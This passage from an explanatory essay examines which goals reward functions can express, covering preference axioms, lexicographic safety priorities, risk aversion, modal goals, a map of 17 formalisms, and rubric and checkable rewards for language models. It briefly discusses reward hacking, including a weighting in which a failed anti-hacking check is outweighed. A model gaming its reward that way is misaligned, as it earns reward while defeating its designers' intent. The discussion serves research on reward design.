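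Alice could avoid the reversal by sticking to her original plan, but then the robot may do X only because the coin could have landed the other way. This seems hard to defend for a single run. Sticking to the plan makes more sense if Alice operates a thousand robots and wants to limit their total accidents, because the safe runs then actually happen. She could give a low utility to every history of the whole fleet with too many accidents. This goal satisfies independence, although the right reward for one robot depends on what the others have done.

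### Priorities that nothing can outweigh

Alice may want her drinks robot never to accept a greater risk of injuring a guest in order to serve more drinks. If the penalty for an injury is 1,000,000, the robot will accept any risk below one in a million to gain 1 unit of reward. Raising the penalty to a billion only lowers the threshold to one in a billion. An infinite penalty would make every risky policy infinitely bad, so a robot that couldn't avoid all risk would have no reason to prefer a 1% chance of injury to a 50% chance.

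This goal violates continuity but can satisfy the other three classical axioms. For this case, Shakerinava and colleagues build on a theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954. Hausner proved that preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence always have a utility function whose values are vectors, or lists of numbers. Alice compares two lotteries by the first number in each list and moves on to the next only if there is a tie. This is called a lexicographic comparison because dictionaries order words the same way.

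For example, she could use minus the probability of an injury as the first number and the expected value of the drinks as the second. A policy with (−0.01, 50) beats one with (−0.02, 500), but loses to one with (−0.01, 60). She can add any multiple of the first number to the second without changing the ranking, because the second number matters only between policies whose first numbers are equal. But adding even a tiny multiple of the second number to the first would let a large enough gain in drinks make up for a higher risk of injury.

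Shakerinava and colleagues extend the theorem to sequences of events. If preferences also satisfy memorylessness, with an exception for events that end the run, then

u(t·h) = r(t) + Γ(t)u(h)

This looks like the equation for ordinary rewards, but r(t) is now a vector and the discount Γ(t) is a square matrix. The matrix has zeros above its diagonal, so a lower priority cannot affect a higher one. Its diagonal entries are positive unless the event ends the run, in which case the whole matrix is zero.

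Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many numbers the vectors need. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two are enough if preferences over safe outcomes satisfy continuity and the goal meets an axiom called Safety First. This axiom concerns a disaster so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. The disaster has a utility of (−1, 0), and a safe outcome has a utility of (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility.

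Suppose the robot delivers a drink, with an ordinary reward of 2 and a discount of 0.5. Afterwards there is a 10% chance of a disaster and a 90% chance of a safe future worth 3. Together, these outcomes have a utility of (−0.1, 2.7). The reward vector for the delivery is (0, 2), and the matrix has rows (1, 0) and (2, 0.5). Multiplying the matrix by the future utility gives (−0.1, 1.15), and adding the reward vector gives (−0.1, 3.15). The second number is correct because a safe run is worth 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 and has a 90% chance, which gives 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.15.

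The entry of 2 below the diagonal makes a matrix necessary. It cancels the reward for the drink in runs that later end in disaster, which a separate discount for each number couldn't do.

### What absolute priorities keep and cost

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, in a finite environment, a lexicographic goal, like an ordinary reward, has a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and is best from every starting state. Goals with limits on averages lack this property because they also violate independence.

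The theorem assumes that every diagonal entry of the matrix is below 1, like an ordinary discount. The Safety First matrix has a 1 in the top corner, because a disaster counts the same whenever it happens. The matrix therefore meets the assumption only if the designer also discounts future disasters, which would give the agent a reason to postpone them.

Absolute priorities can also be impractical. If leaving the cupboard raises the chance of an injury by even one in a billion, the drinks robot should stay there forever, because serving drinks matters only when it adds no risk. Defenders of scalar reward can point out that people routinely accept small risks of injury, for example by driving to a shop, so a large finite penalty may describe people's goals better. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that goals allowing no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice.

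They also note that an ordinary reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment. Suppose every deterministic policy earns between 0 and 100 from drinks, and any two unequal risks differ by at least one percentage point. A reward with a penalty of more than 10,000 then ranks all these policies correctly. This fails if the robot can randomise, because the difference in risk between two policies can then be as small as we like.

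### Penalties for variability

People often care about how much results vary as well as their average. Suppose a coin flip gives the robot a reward of 0 or 1, and the robot then picks 0 or 1 to add to the total. Alice scores each policy by its average total minus a penalty times the variance, with the penalty set to 3 in the table.

| Policy | Possible totals | Average | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
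| Always pick 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Pick the opposite of the coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always pick 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Copy the coin | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Whenever the penalty is above 2, the robot does best by picking the opposite of how the coin landed, so it needs to remember the result. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. They attribute the problem to temporal indifference and suggest adding the missing information to the state.

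With that information, a reward can make the best policy optimal, but it still can't reproduce Alice's whole ranking, because her goal also violates independence. She prefers a certain total of 2 to a certain total of 1. Suppose each option is replaced by a 50% chance of that option and a 50% chance of a total of 1. The first becomes an even gamble between 1 and 2, which scores 0.75. The second is still a certain total of 1, which scores 1, so her preference reverses.

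Another kind of risk aversion satisfies all four classical axioms. Alice can apply a utility function that rises more slowly as her total reward grows, such as the square root. If her total so far is 0, she prefers a certain gain of 4 to an even chance of gaining 10 or nothing, because their expected utilities are 2 and 1.58. If her total so far is 100, the expected utilities are 10.20 and 10.24, so she prefers the gamble. Past rewards have reversed her preference, which violates temporal indifference.

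Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards with a fixed discount can't in general express risk-averse goals. If the discount is at least 0.5 and two rewards put all infinite trajectories in the same order, one reward's return must equal the other's multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. A designer therefore can't find a second reward whose return is the square root or logarithm of the first one's, or any other standard risk-averse utility function of it.

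The proof includes trajectories that are impossible in the environment. In an environment that branches like a tree, each final state reveals the path that led to it, so a designer can apply any transformation to the return. Skalse and Abate reply that this requires detailed knowledge of the environment and that the resulting reward would not work in a different one.

Bowling and colleagues' variable discounts allow another exception. Suppose an undiscounted total G has the exponential utility 1 − 2^(−G). A delivery that adds 1 to the total can have a Markov reward of 1/2 and a discount of 1/2. Two deliveries are then worth 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, which equals 1 − 2^(−2). The discount reproduces the risk aversion because each delivery halves the value of later ones. This works because the strength of exponential risk aversion doesn't depend on the total so far.

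### Keeping a running total

For many other risk-sensitive goals, the agent needs to remember only a running total. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* calls this total the stock and updates it after each reward r:

new stock = (old stock + r)/γ

Dividing by the discount expresses past rewards in the same units as future ones. With a discount of 0.9 and no initial stock, a reward of 1.8 becomes a stock of 2, because 1.8 now is worth the same as 2 one step later.

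If the agent observes the stock along with the state, a policy that depends only on these two can be optimal for many goals that would otherwise need the whole history. Examples include maximising the average of the worst 10% of results and keeping several quantities near their targets. The algorithms estimate each policy's whole distribution of returns, not just the average return. In the video game Pong, researchers could make a single trained agent aim for different final scores by changing its initial stock.

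The paper also extends the method of constructing rewards. It turns some of these objectives into ordinary reward maximisation by including the stock in the state. Without discounting, the reward for a step can be the change in the utility of the stock. With a square-root utility, a gain of 4 has a reward of 2 if the stock is 0, but only 0.20 if it is 100. This is like the history-dependent reward from Bowling and colleagues, with one number in place of the history. The paper proves that its distributional methods can optimise some objectives that this reduction can't handle.

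### Options that Alice can't compare

Completeness fails if Alice can't rank a fast, risky route against a slow, safe one. This differs from finding them equally good. If she found them equally good, making the fast route one minute faster should lead her to prefer it, but she may still be unable to rank them.

Researchers who learn rewards from human comparisons often discard answers that two trajectories are incomparable. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats these answers as information about conflicting objectives. A person can judge the first trajectory better than the second, worse, equal or incomparable. The model gives each trajectory a vector of utilities, with one number for each objective.

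The model turns the difference between two vectors into four scores and converts these into probabilities. Suppose there are two objectives, and the model's other settings are 1 for sensitivity to conflict, 1 for indifference and 0 for incomparability. If the first trajectory is 3 units better on both objectives, the model predicts an 84% chance that the person prefers it. If it is 3 units better on one and 3 units worse on the other, the model predicts a 94% chance of "incomparable".

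Allowing the answer "incomparable" makes the rewards harder to learn. This answer should be likely when two trajectories conflict strongly, whichever one comes first, but less likely when their utilities are equal. The error that the algorithm minimises therefore has two low regions with a higher one between them. Drago and colleagues prove that any model with the behaviour they require has this lack of convexity, so a learning algorithm may settle on a solution that isn't the best one. They also assume that the designer knows how many objectives there are.

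A vector reward records the conflict but doesn't resolve it, so someone still has to choose among the policies that no other policy beats on every objective. Defenders of scalar reward can reply that a robot has to take some route, and that a weighted sum with positive weights would be consistent with every comparison Alice did make. That is enough to respect a partial order, but it doesn't meet Bowling and colleagues' standard, because the weights add preferences that Alice doesn't have.

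### Majorities that form a cycle

Transitivity can fail when a robot serves a group, even if each member has consistent preferences. Suppose Alice, Carol and Dan share a robot that can clean, cook or garden. The table shows how much each person values each job.

| Job | Alice | Carol | Dan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 0 | 8 | 18 |
| Cook | 6 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Garden | 0 | 3 | 10 | 13 |

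Suppose a robot has three owners, Alice, Carol and Dan. Alice and Dan prefer cleaning to cooking, Alice and Carol prefer cooking to gardening, and Carol and Dan prefer gardening to cleaning. Whichever task the robot does, two of its three owners want it to switch to another. A reward that followed the majority would have to rank cleaning above cooking, cooking above gardening, and gardening above cleaning, which is impossible.

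Bowling and colleagues respond that "no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences". That is reasonable for one person, but groups often decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. The group can remove the cycle by adding up utilities, which puts cleaning first, but this requires a common scale for different people's preferences. If Carol's numbers were doubled, cooking would win with 26. The group could instead count only unanimous preferences, but the three owners don't all agree about any pair of jobs, so no two jobs could be compared.

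### An optimal policy without a reward

A goal that no reward can represent may still have an optimal policy. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that an optimal policy exists whenever every run has the same finite length and preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and consistency, a weaker form of independence. Under consistency, mixing two lotteries with a third can turn a strict preference into a tie but cannot reverse it.

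One example involves an unacceptable risk. Alice ranks lotteries that could end in disaster only by the probability of disaster, and ranks the others by expected utility. She prefers two drinks to one, but is indifferent between them when each is mixed with the same chance of disaster. Her preferences violate independence and continuity but satisfy consistency.

The proof constructs the policy by working backwards. For every history that is one step from the end, it picks the action that leads to the best lottery. It then moves back one step and does the same, taking the later choices as fixed. It never needs a number to measure how good a lottery is. The resulting policy is deterministic, but it may depend on the whole history.

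The theorem also covers absolute priorities in tasks of fixed length. It doesn't cover Alice's limit on average safety or her penalty for variance, because in both examples mixing reverses a strict preference. Its assumptions rule out incomparable options and cyclic preferences.

### When several rewards reduce to one

Designers often have separate rewards for different objectives and want to combine them into one. Skalse and Abate show that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of all policies based on several rewards only if a weighted sum of those rewards can. Their theorem resembles Harsanyi's result about combining people's utilities, but it applies only to the lotteries that policies can produce in a given environment.

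Suppose a robot can clean Alice's room or Carol's, and the goal is to maximise the lower of their two expected benefits. Always cleaning the same room gives one person 1 and the other 0, so the lower benefit is 0. Tossing a coin at the start to choose the room raises it to 1/2, because each person then has an expected benefit of 1/2. Any single reward values the coin toss at the average of the other two policies, so it can't rank the coin toss above both.

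The table lists common ways of combining rewards and the special cases in which a single reward is enough.

| Objective | When a single reward is enough |
|---|---|
| Follow a strict order of priority | All rewards that distinguish between policies rank them in the same order or in exactly opposite orders |
| Maximise the lowest value | One reward always has the lowest value, whatever the policy |
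| Meet as many thresholds as possible | Every threshold is met by all policies or by none |
| Maximise one reward once another reaches a minimum | Both rewards give the same ranking, every policy reaches the minimum, or no policy exceeds it |

These conditions concern the ranking of all policies, including randomised ones, not just the choice of the best one. When no single reward is suitable, Skalse and Abate suggest training the policy directly on a smooth function of the separate values, such as a smoothed minimum.

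### What several thresholds can express

Vector rewards can also represent lists of acceptable policies that a single reward cannot. Miura gives each reward a threshold and accepts a policy only if it meets all of them. For any consistent list of deterministic policies, some set of rewards and thresholds separates the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones, with no more rewards than there are unacceptable policies.

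Alice can use two rewards for the robot that should do a different job on each shift, one for cleaning and one for inspecting, each with a threshold of 0.5. The robot doesn't have to remember its morning job. The discounted count is 4/3 for mornings and 2/3 for evenings, so both acceptable policies score 4/3 on one job and 2/3 on the other and pass both thresholds. The two bad policies fail because they score 2 on one job and 0 on the other.

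But this guarantee covers only deterministic policies. The robot could toss a coin on the first day to choose a job, then do that job on every shift. Its expected score is 1 for each job, so it meets both thresholds even though it never does both jobs in the same run. Miura notes that goals of this kind violate independence. Here, mixing two unacceptable policies produces an acceptable one. Adding the morning job to the state is safer if Alice cares about each run.

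### Is a single reward enough?

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximization of reward". Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022), which Shakerinava and colleagues summarise as arguing that a single reward can encourage unsafe or undesirable behaviour where safety is critical.

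The two papers partly address different questions. An agent might develop every ability we associate with intelligence by maximising one number, even if no number represents what its designer wants. The mathematical results about goals therefore don't refute the hypothesis about intelligence. And even if that hypothesis is true, a designer may not be able to express a particular goal as a reward.

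Vamplew and colleagues are right that, in general, no finite penalty can give safety absolute priority. But many conflicts between objectives allow trade-offs. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a driverless taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If its designer can set rates of exchange between these objectives, such as how much delay to accept to avoid a given risk, and the same rates apply in all circumstances, a weighted sum is enough. Separate rewards are still useful while the designer is undecided, because a single total hides the rates that someone has to choose.

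## Which goals are about more than what actually happens?

Setting exchange rates between objectives is enough only if Alice's goal depends only on what happens. She may also care about what the robot could have done, or about how it made its choices. The same history can then be acceptable in one case and unacceptable in another.

### Staying able to return

Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. The agent never has to go back, but going back must remain possible. They call such goals modal, a term philosophers use for facts about what is possible or necessary, rather than what is actually the case.

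Suppose a robot starts in a house and can work there or in the garden. Alice finds garden work more useful, but she wants the robot to always be able to get back inside. At one house, the garden door opens from both sides, while at another it locks behind the robot.

| Policy | History | Door opens from both sides | Door locks behind the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the house | House on every step | Acceptable | Acceptable |
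| Go to the garden and work there | House, then garden on every step | Acceptable and more useful | Unacceptable |

Each policy produces the same history at both houses, because a robot working in the garden never tries the door. A reward and discount therefore give each policy the same value at both houses, so they rank the two policies in the same order. Alice ranks them in opposite orders at the two houses. A reward that depends on the whole history has the same problem. So does the preference relation that Bowling and colleagues use, because it ranks histories without reference to the environment.

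### When a reward can represent a modal goal

Skalse and Abate define a modal reward as a function of the state, the action and the environment's transition probabilities. In this example, the reward could be 0.2 for each step of work in the house. For each step in the garden, it would be 1 if the robot can get back in and 0 if it can't.

They prove that for any single environment, some ordinary Markov reward ranks policies the same way as the modal one. To get it, Alice inserts that environment's transition probabilities into the modal reward and writes down the resulting numbers. But different environments may need different ordinary rewards. A modal reward is called "vacuous" if one ordinary reward works in every environment. For example, a modal reward that only doubled every number when the door locked would be vacuous.

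The negative half of this theorem mostly restates the definition, so its importance depends on whether useful modal goals are vacuous. The garden goal is not vacuous, and neither is any other goal that reverses a preference when what is possible changes. Alice could write a separate reward for each house, but Skalse and Abate object that she would have to list every state from which the robot can return.

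Modal goals can also make behaviour more robust. If a simulation understates how often a robot slips, and the robot learns only to stay out of a fire, it may walk along the fire's edge. Skalse and Abate suggest telling it to avoid any state from which it could quickly enter an unsafe one.

### Learning what is possible

Skalse and Abate outline an algorithm that would learn these possibilities during training. It uses side tasks called affordances, each with its own reward and discount. One side task tests whether the robot can return to the house. It gives a reward of 1 whenever the robot enters or stays inside, with a discount of 0.99. From the garden, the best possible value is 100 if the door opens and 0 if it is locked.

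The algorithm then multiplies the reward for useful work by tanh of this value. Tanh is 0 at 0 and almost exactly 1 at 100, so a step of garden work earns about 1 with a working door and 0 with a locked one. To discourage risky states, the algorithm can instead use a side task that rewards entering the fire, with a discount of 0.7, and subtract the best possible value as a penalty. If the fire ends the run, the penalty is 1 for a state one move from the fire, 0.7 for two moves and 0.24 for five.

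The robot keeps one table of action values for its main task and one for each side task, and updates them all as it acts. Q-learning suits the side tasks because it can estimate the value of returning even while the robot is doing something else. Skalse and Abate expect the method to converge to the best policy in small environments, but they leave proof, implementation and tests to future work.

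The example formula for returning has a flaw if the main task has negative rewards. If every step gives a reward of -0.1, multiplying by 0 removes the penalty, which gives the robot a reason to lock itself out. The robot also has to get stuck at least once to learn that the door locks, so someone must be able to let it back in during training.

### Choosing at random

Alice might want a robot to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. Skalse and Abate note that no Markov reward makes this the only optimal policy. Suppose a policy mixes rock and paper in the same state. If one move leads to a higher expected total reward, always picking that move is better. If the totals are equal, always picking rock is just as good, so the mixed policy is never the only optimal one.

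This argument holds only if the robot can observe the state that the reward depends on. A robot that can't tell whether it has already rung a bell may do best by ringing it at random.

The same problem affects goals about how often the agent visits each state. Suppose a guard robot chooses between two gates every night, and Alice wants it at the north gate 70% of the time. If one gate has a higher reward, the optimal policy is always to go there. If the rewards are equal, every policy is optimal, including one that never guards the north gate.

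In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) show how to reach such goals with a reward that changes during training. Their method covers any goal of minimising a convex function of the expected visits, such as the squared distance from a target. A function is convex if a mixture of two visit patterns never scores worse than the average of their scores.

In each round, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm finds the best policy for the current reward. For the squared distance, the next reward for each gate is twice the difference between its target share and its average share so far. The table starts with an arbitrary policy.

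| Round | North gate's average share so far | Reward for north | Reward for south | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | Always north |
| 2 | 1.00 | −0.60 | 0.60 | Always south |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.40 | Always north |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.07 | −0.07 | Always north |
| 5 | 0.75 | −0.10 | 0.10 | Always south |

After ten rounds, seven of the policies are "always north" and three are "always south", so their average matches the target exactly. The designer can turn this average into a single policy that picks the north gate with probability 0.7 every night. Choosing one of the ten policies at random and keeping it would give the same expected visits but would leave one gate permanently unguarded.

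Exploration is another goal of this kind. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) describes it as maximising the entropy of the agent's visits, a measure of how evenly they are spread. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) also uses a sequence of rewards to get close to the maximum. If the environment is small and fully known, the designer can solve the problem directly by convex optimisation. According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), imitating an expert's visits can be solved in the same way.

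### A map of 17 formalisms

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms for specifying objectives. For every ordered pair, they determined whether the first formalism can express, in every environment, all the rankings of policies that the second can. They found three groups of three formalisms in which all the members are equally expressive, which leaves 11 distinct cases.

| Basis for ranking policies | Strictly more expressive than |
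|---|---|
| Markov reward with a fixed discount | None of the others |
| Average reward per step | None of the others |
| Probability of satisfying a temporal logic formula | None of the others |
| Reward machine | Markov reward |
| Markov reward plus a term for the policy's action probabilities | Markov reward |
| Any function of the expected discounted reward | Markov reward |
| Expected value of any function of the trajectory | Markov reward, average reward, temporal logic and reward machines |
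| Any function of the probability distribution over trajectories | All of the above |
| Any ranking of these distributions | All of the above |
| Any function that gives each policy a number | All of the above except rankings of distributions |
| Any ranking of policies | All of the above |

Some goals set a threshold on a probability. Suppose Alice wants the robot to take the left route at least half the time and has no other preference. If the reward is 1 for left and 0 for right, the expected reward equals the probability of going left. A function of the expected reward that gives 1 from one half upwards and 0 below then represents her goal. The expected value of a function of the trajectory can't represent it. That function would have to score left above right, so always going left would score higher than a coin toss, although Alice finds both equally good.

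A goal can also depend on how random the robot's choice is. Suppose both routes are worth 1 and the designer adds the entropy of the choice, which is 0.69 for a coin toss and 0 for a certain choice. The coin toss is then worth 1.69, while always taking the same route is worth 1. Subramani and colleagues subtract the entropy instead, which makes the coin toss worse than either route. No function of the trajectory can produce either ranking, because the expected value of a coin toss is always halfway between the values of the two routes.

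A function of the expected reward can also express the goal of doing a different job on each shift. In the earlier example, mornings had a discounted count of 4/3 and evenings 2/3. Suppose cleaning earns 1 in the morning and −2 in the evening, while inspecting earns −1 and 2. The two policies that switch jobs between shifts then have expected rewards of 8/3 and −8/3, and the two that repeat the same job have 0. Taking the absolute value ranks both switching policies equally, above the other two.

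But if the robot tosses a coin on the first day to choose between the two good policies, its expected reward is 0, so it scores as badly as a robot that repeats a job. The map doesn't cover this case, because Subramani and colleagues compare only policies whose choices depend on the current state. They note that some of their results change when policies can use memory.

Absolute priorities can produce rankings that no numerical score can represent. Suppose Alice cares first about the probability of one event and uses the probability of another only to break ties. To match her ranking, the scores would need a separate, non-overlapping interval for each value of the first probability, to hold the possible values of the second. Each interval would contain a different fraction, but there are more possible probabilities than fractions, so no such scores exist.

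### What extra expressiveness costs

Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the formalisms at the top of their map is practical to optimise in general, although they did not test this. Some of their proofs rely on unrealistic resources. For example, to express any function of the distribution over trajectories, they use one reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, which means 400 reward functions for a world with 10 states and 4 actions.

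Another proof encodes a whole trajectory as a single number. With a discount of 0.1 and rewards of 0 or 1, the rewards 1, 0, 1 and 1 have a discounted total of 1.011, so the digits record the entire sequence. A function of this total can therefore depend on anything that happened. But a computer that stores 16 digits can't record rewards beyond about 16 steps, and two very different trajectories can have almost identical totals.

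Abel and Ho suggest that researchers chose their rules for combining rewards largely so that values would be easy to calculate one step at a time. They point out that average reward, for instance, is harder to compute than discounted reward.

A more expressive goal can still be practical. Zahavy and colleagues' goals have no fixed reward, but standard algorithms can solve them in rounds because the goals are convex. The 50% threshold is harder to learn because raising the chance of going left from 10% to 20% doesn't change the score, so the learner can't tell that it is improving. Convexity can also be lost in practice. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* notes that maximising entropy is no longer a convex problem when a neural network represents the policy.

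### Goals without an objective

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue that evolution involves a kind of goal-directed behaviour that reward can't capture. They use the axioms from Bowling and colleagues to identify where living things depart from the reward hypothesis, which they don't dispute "on its own terms".

Hamidi and Deacon's model is open-ended search, in which a process keeps producing new forms instead of converging on a best one. Organisms move into new niches, change their surroundings and only have to be good enough to survive. Hamidi and Deacon argue that this violates completeness, because nothing makes grass better or worse than grasshoppers. They also argue that an animal's drives violate independence, because hunger and temperature set limits to stay within, not quantities to maximise. An animal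 that gathers food within a fixed risk budget has the same kind of goal as Alice's robot with its limit on average safety.

The argument about completeness is weak. Being unable to rank grass against grasshoppers matters only if someone's goal requires the comparison. Hamidi and Deacon say that evolution has no purposes and can't be an agent, so the incomplete preferences don't seem to belong to anyone. Besides, a pass-or-fail test of survival is a complete ranking in which all survivors are tied.

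The argument about independence is stronger, but it depends on how the limit works. A limit on average risk can violate independence, as Alice's safety limit did. A lethal body temperature, however, kills the animal in a particular life, so a utility of 1 for histories in which the animal survives and 0 for the rest respects that limit and satisfies independence.

Hamidi and Deacon argue more convincingly that useful behaviour can arise without anyone maximising an objective. But that claim is about where behaviour comes from, and it doesn't identify a goal that a designer could state but couldn't write a reward function for. They also ask where rewards come from, which the reward hypothesis doesn't address.

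### Enlarging what counts as an outcome

A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that these goals fail only because the outcomes are described in too little detail. If each history includes whether the garden door is locked, the robot's histories at the two houses differ, and an ordinary reward function can assign them different values. If a history includes the coin toss that led the robot to go left, Alice can value it more than a history in which the robot was certain to go left.

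Subramani and colleagues raise a related doubt about their own comparison of formalisms. Suppose an environment has finitely many trajectories and Alice judges policies only by their distributions over those trajectories. If her preferences also satisfy continuity and independence, some function of the trajectory represents her goal, so she may gain little from the more expressive formalisms.

The defender's reply, taken to its limit, leaves the hypothesis with almost no content. If every outcome includes the robot's whole policy, Alice can choose any score for each policy and give it as the reward on every run. This covers every goal that assigns numbers to policies, but still leaves out cyclical preferences, incomparable options and some absolute priorities. Independence also no longer rules out any choice between policies. Preferring a coin toss between the two routes to taking either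 one for certain used to violate it, but "left after a coin toss" and "left for certain" are now different outcomes.

Some additions cause far fewer problems than others. If histories include a sensor reading of whether the door is locked, the hypothesis still rules out many goals. Adding the robot's action probabilities in its current state requires access to its policy, but a learner can still calculate values one step at a time, so entropy bonuses are practical. If the reward depends on the whole policy, changing an action in one state can change the rewards in every other state, and the learner can no longer use the step-by-step calculation that makes Markov reward useful.

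## What does this mean for giving objectives to AI agents?

Alice's robot will do what she wants only if four things go right:

1. Some reward represents her goal.
2. She finds that reward, or one close enough to it.
3. Training produces an agent that earns a lot of it.
4. The agent pursues her goal, and not something else that earned the same reward during training.

Abel and colleagues and Bowling and colleagues studied whether a reward exists for a given goal. Their algorithms also help Alice find that reward, provided she can already list good policies or answer questions about gambles consistently. Neither paper covers training or what the agent learns to pursue.

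### Driving rewards that favoured a crash

Designers can miss a suitable reward even when one exists. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 published papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. For nine of the papers' reward functions, they could compare the total reward for a car that crashes halfway to its destination with the total for one that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crashing car the higher total.

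Another test used the continuity axiom. Suppose arriving is worth 1, staying parked 0 and crashing −9. Driving is then as good as staying parked if the car arrives on 90% of trips, or nine successful trips per crash. If each trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, driving has the higher expected reward when the car averages more than 95 km between crashes. Raising that threshold to a million kilometres would require a crash penalty about 100,000 times the reward for arriving.

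Knox and colleagues roughly estimated that a car could crash 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable under even the strictest of the nine rewards. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The calculations also left out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training.

An agent that still drives badly may respond to a large crash penalty by never moving, so a small penalty can help at first. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the true reward fixed and adding a separate, temporary adjustment that starts with a small penalty and raises it as the agent improves. But all eight research teams that described their design process had changed the reward itself by trial and error until the car drove well. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found too little emphasis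 on reward design in autonomous driving.

Preferring arriving to parking, and parking to crashing, satisfies all five axioms. A reward function could therefore have represented these designers' goal, but most of them wrote one that represents a different goal.

### Four current ways to set an objective

Designers of current agents rarely use either construction algorithm, and mostly use one of four other methods or a mixture of them. The table shows what each method uses in place of the algorithms' input. All four rely on the classical axioms, because training maximises an average, so the last column gives only the axiom that seems most doubtful for each method.

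| Method | What the designer supplies | What this replaces | Most doubtful axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | People's comparisons of outputs, and a formula for their errors | Answers about lotteries | Transitivity |
| Checkable reward | A program that recognises success | A list of acceptable policies | Independence |
| Written rubric | Criteria and their weights | Utilities measured with lotteries | Continuity |
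| Reward code written by a language model | A performance score for whole policies | A ranking of policies | Temporal indifference |

A learned reward model is a neural network that predicts which of two outputs people would prefer. It gives each output a single score, so it can't reproduce a cycle in their preferences.

Checkable rewards are common in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run tests on code. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that these rewards are useful only where a verifiable answer exists. If every success earns a reward of 1, a model that always solves the same half of its tasks gets the same average reward as one that solves every task half the time. A designer who strictly prefers the second model violates independence, because the second model's results are a mixture of two equally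 good options: always solving one half of the tasks and always solving the other.

Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a known answer, such as giving medical advice. A language model usually judges each criterion separately. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward for a response y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = w₁s₁(x, y) + w₂s₂(x, y) + …

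where each s is the score on one criterion and each w is its weight. With a weighted sum, a small enough chance of failing any criterion is always worth taking for some gain on the others.

Temporal indifference matters less for language models than for the robots in earlier examples, because a language model's reward usually scores a complete response. A rubric can therefore check that a report mentions a warning exactly once. Even a Markov reward given word by word could express this goal, because a language model's state normally includes all the text so far. Reward code for robots usually scores each step as it happens, so it can express such a goal only if the robot's state records the relevant past.

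### What rubrics can and can't express

Adding up points hides differences between responses. If three criteria are worth 3, 2 and 1 points, a response that meets only the first gets the same reward as one that meets only the other two. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) instead use the pattern of criteria a response meets to estimate a single underlying quality, much as examiners estimate a student's ability from which questions the student answers correctly. With a small language model, this raised the average score across four sets of tasks by 1.7 points over a standard training method. But the method assumes that every criterion indicates the same quality, so it doesn't help when criteria reflect conflicting goals.

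Some rubrics include a veto. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, a response that makes a listed mistake loses the credit for its answer and for every other criterion. This penalty is finite and doesn't give avoiding the mistake absolute priority, because high scores on other responses can make up for it. A model that makes the mistake 10% of the time and otherwise gets full credit averages 0.9, which beats a model that never makes the mistake but averages 0.8.

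Designers also combine rubrics with checkable rewards. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how an environment will respond to an agent. A language model scores each prediction from 5 to 25, and for some of the data a program adds a score of 0 or 25. The program is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways the designer didn't intend. The two scores are in a ratio of 9 to 1. If the ratio is the weight on each score, a prediction that gets 25 from the judge but fails the program's check earns 22.5, more than the 20.5 earned by one that gets 20 from the judge and passes.

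Measured gains from training on rubrics can be small. In *Autorubric* (2026), the average rubric score on 81 test prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. *Autorubric* also used these prompts to help choose which version of the model to report, so the figures probably overstate the gain. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which uses rubrics to train software agents, describes designing good rubrics as "challenging and largely manual".

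### From a task description to a reward

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a process for people without expertise in reinforcement learning. The designer starts with a description of the task and keeps asking why each objective matters. For a car, "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time", and "drive smoothly" becomes "minimise passenger discomfort". The designer then chooses measurable outcomes to represent these objectives, such as trip time in seconds.

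An algorithm next uses a diagram of causes and effects to choose which outcomes to include in the reward. An outcome is covered if the reward includes it or covers all its direct causes. Suppose sudden braking is the only cause of discomfort, and braking and distance are the only causes of fuel use. Measuring discomfort and fuel use takes 3 units of resources each, but measuring braking and distance takes 1 unit each. Including braking and distance therefore covers discomfort and fuel use with 2 units instead of 6. The algorithm finds the covering set that takes the fewest resources to measure, and does so in polynomial time.

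Rewarding causes instead of the outcomes that matter saves money, but it is risky if the diagram of causes leaves one out. For example, a reward based on braking wouldn't penalise taking bends too fast, which also makes passengers uncomfortable.

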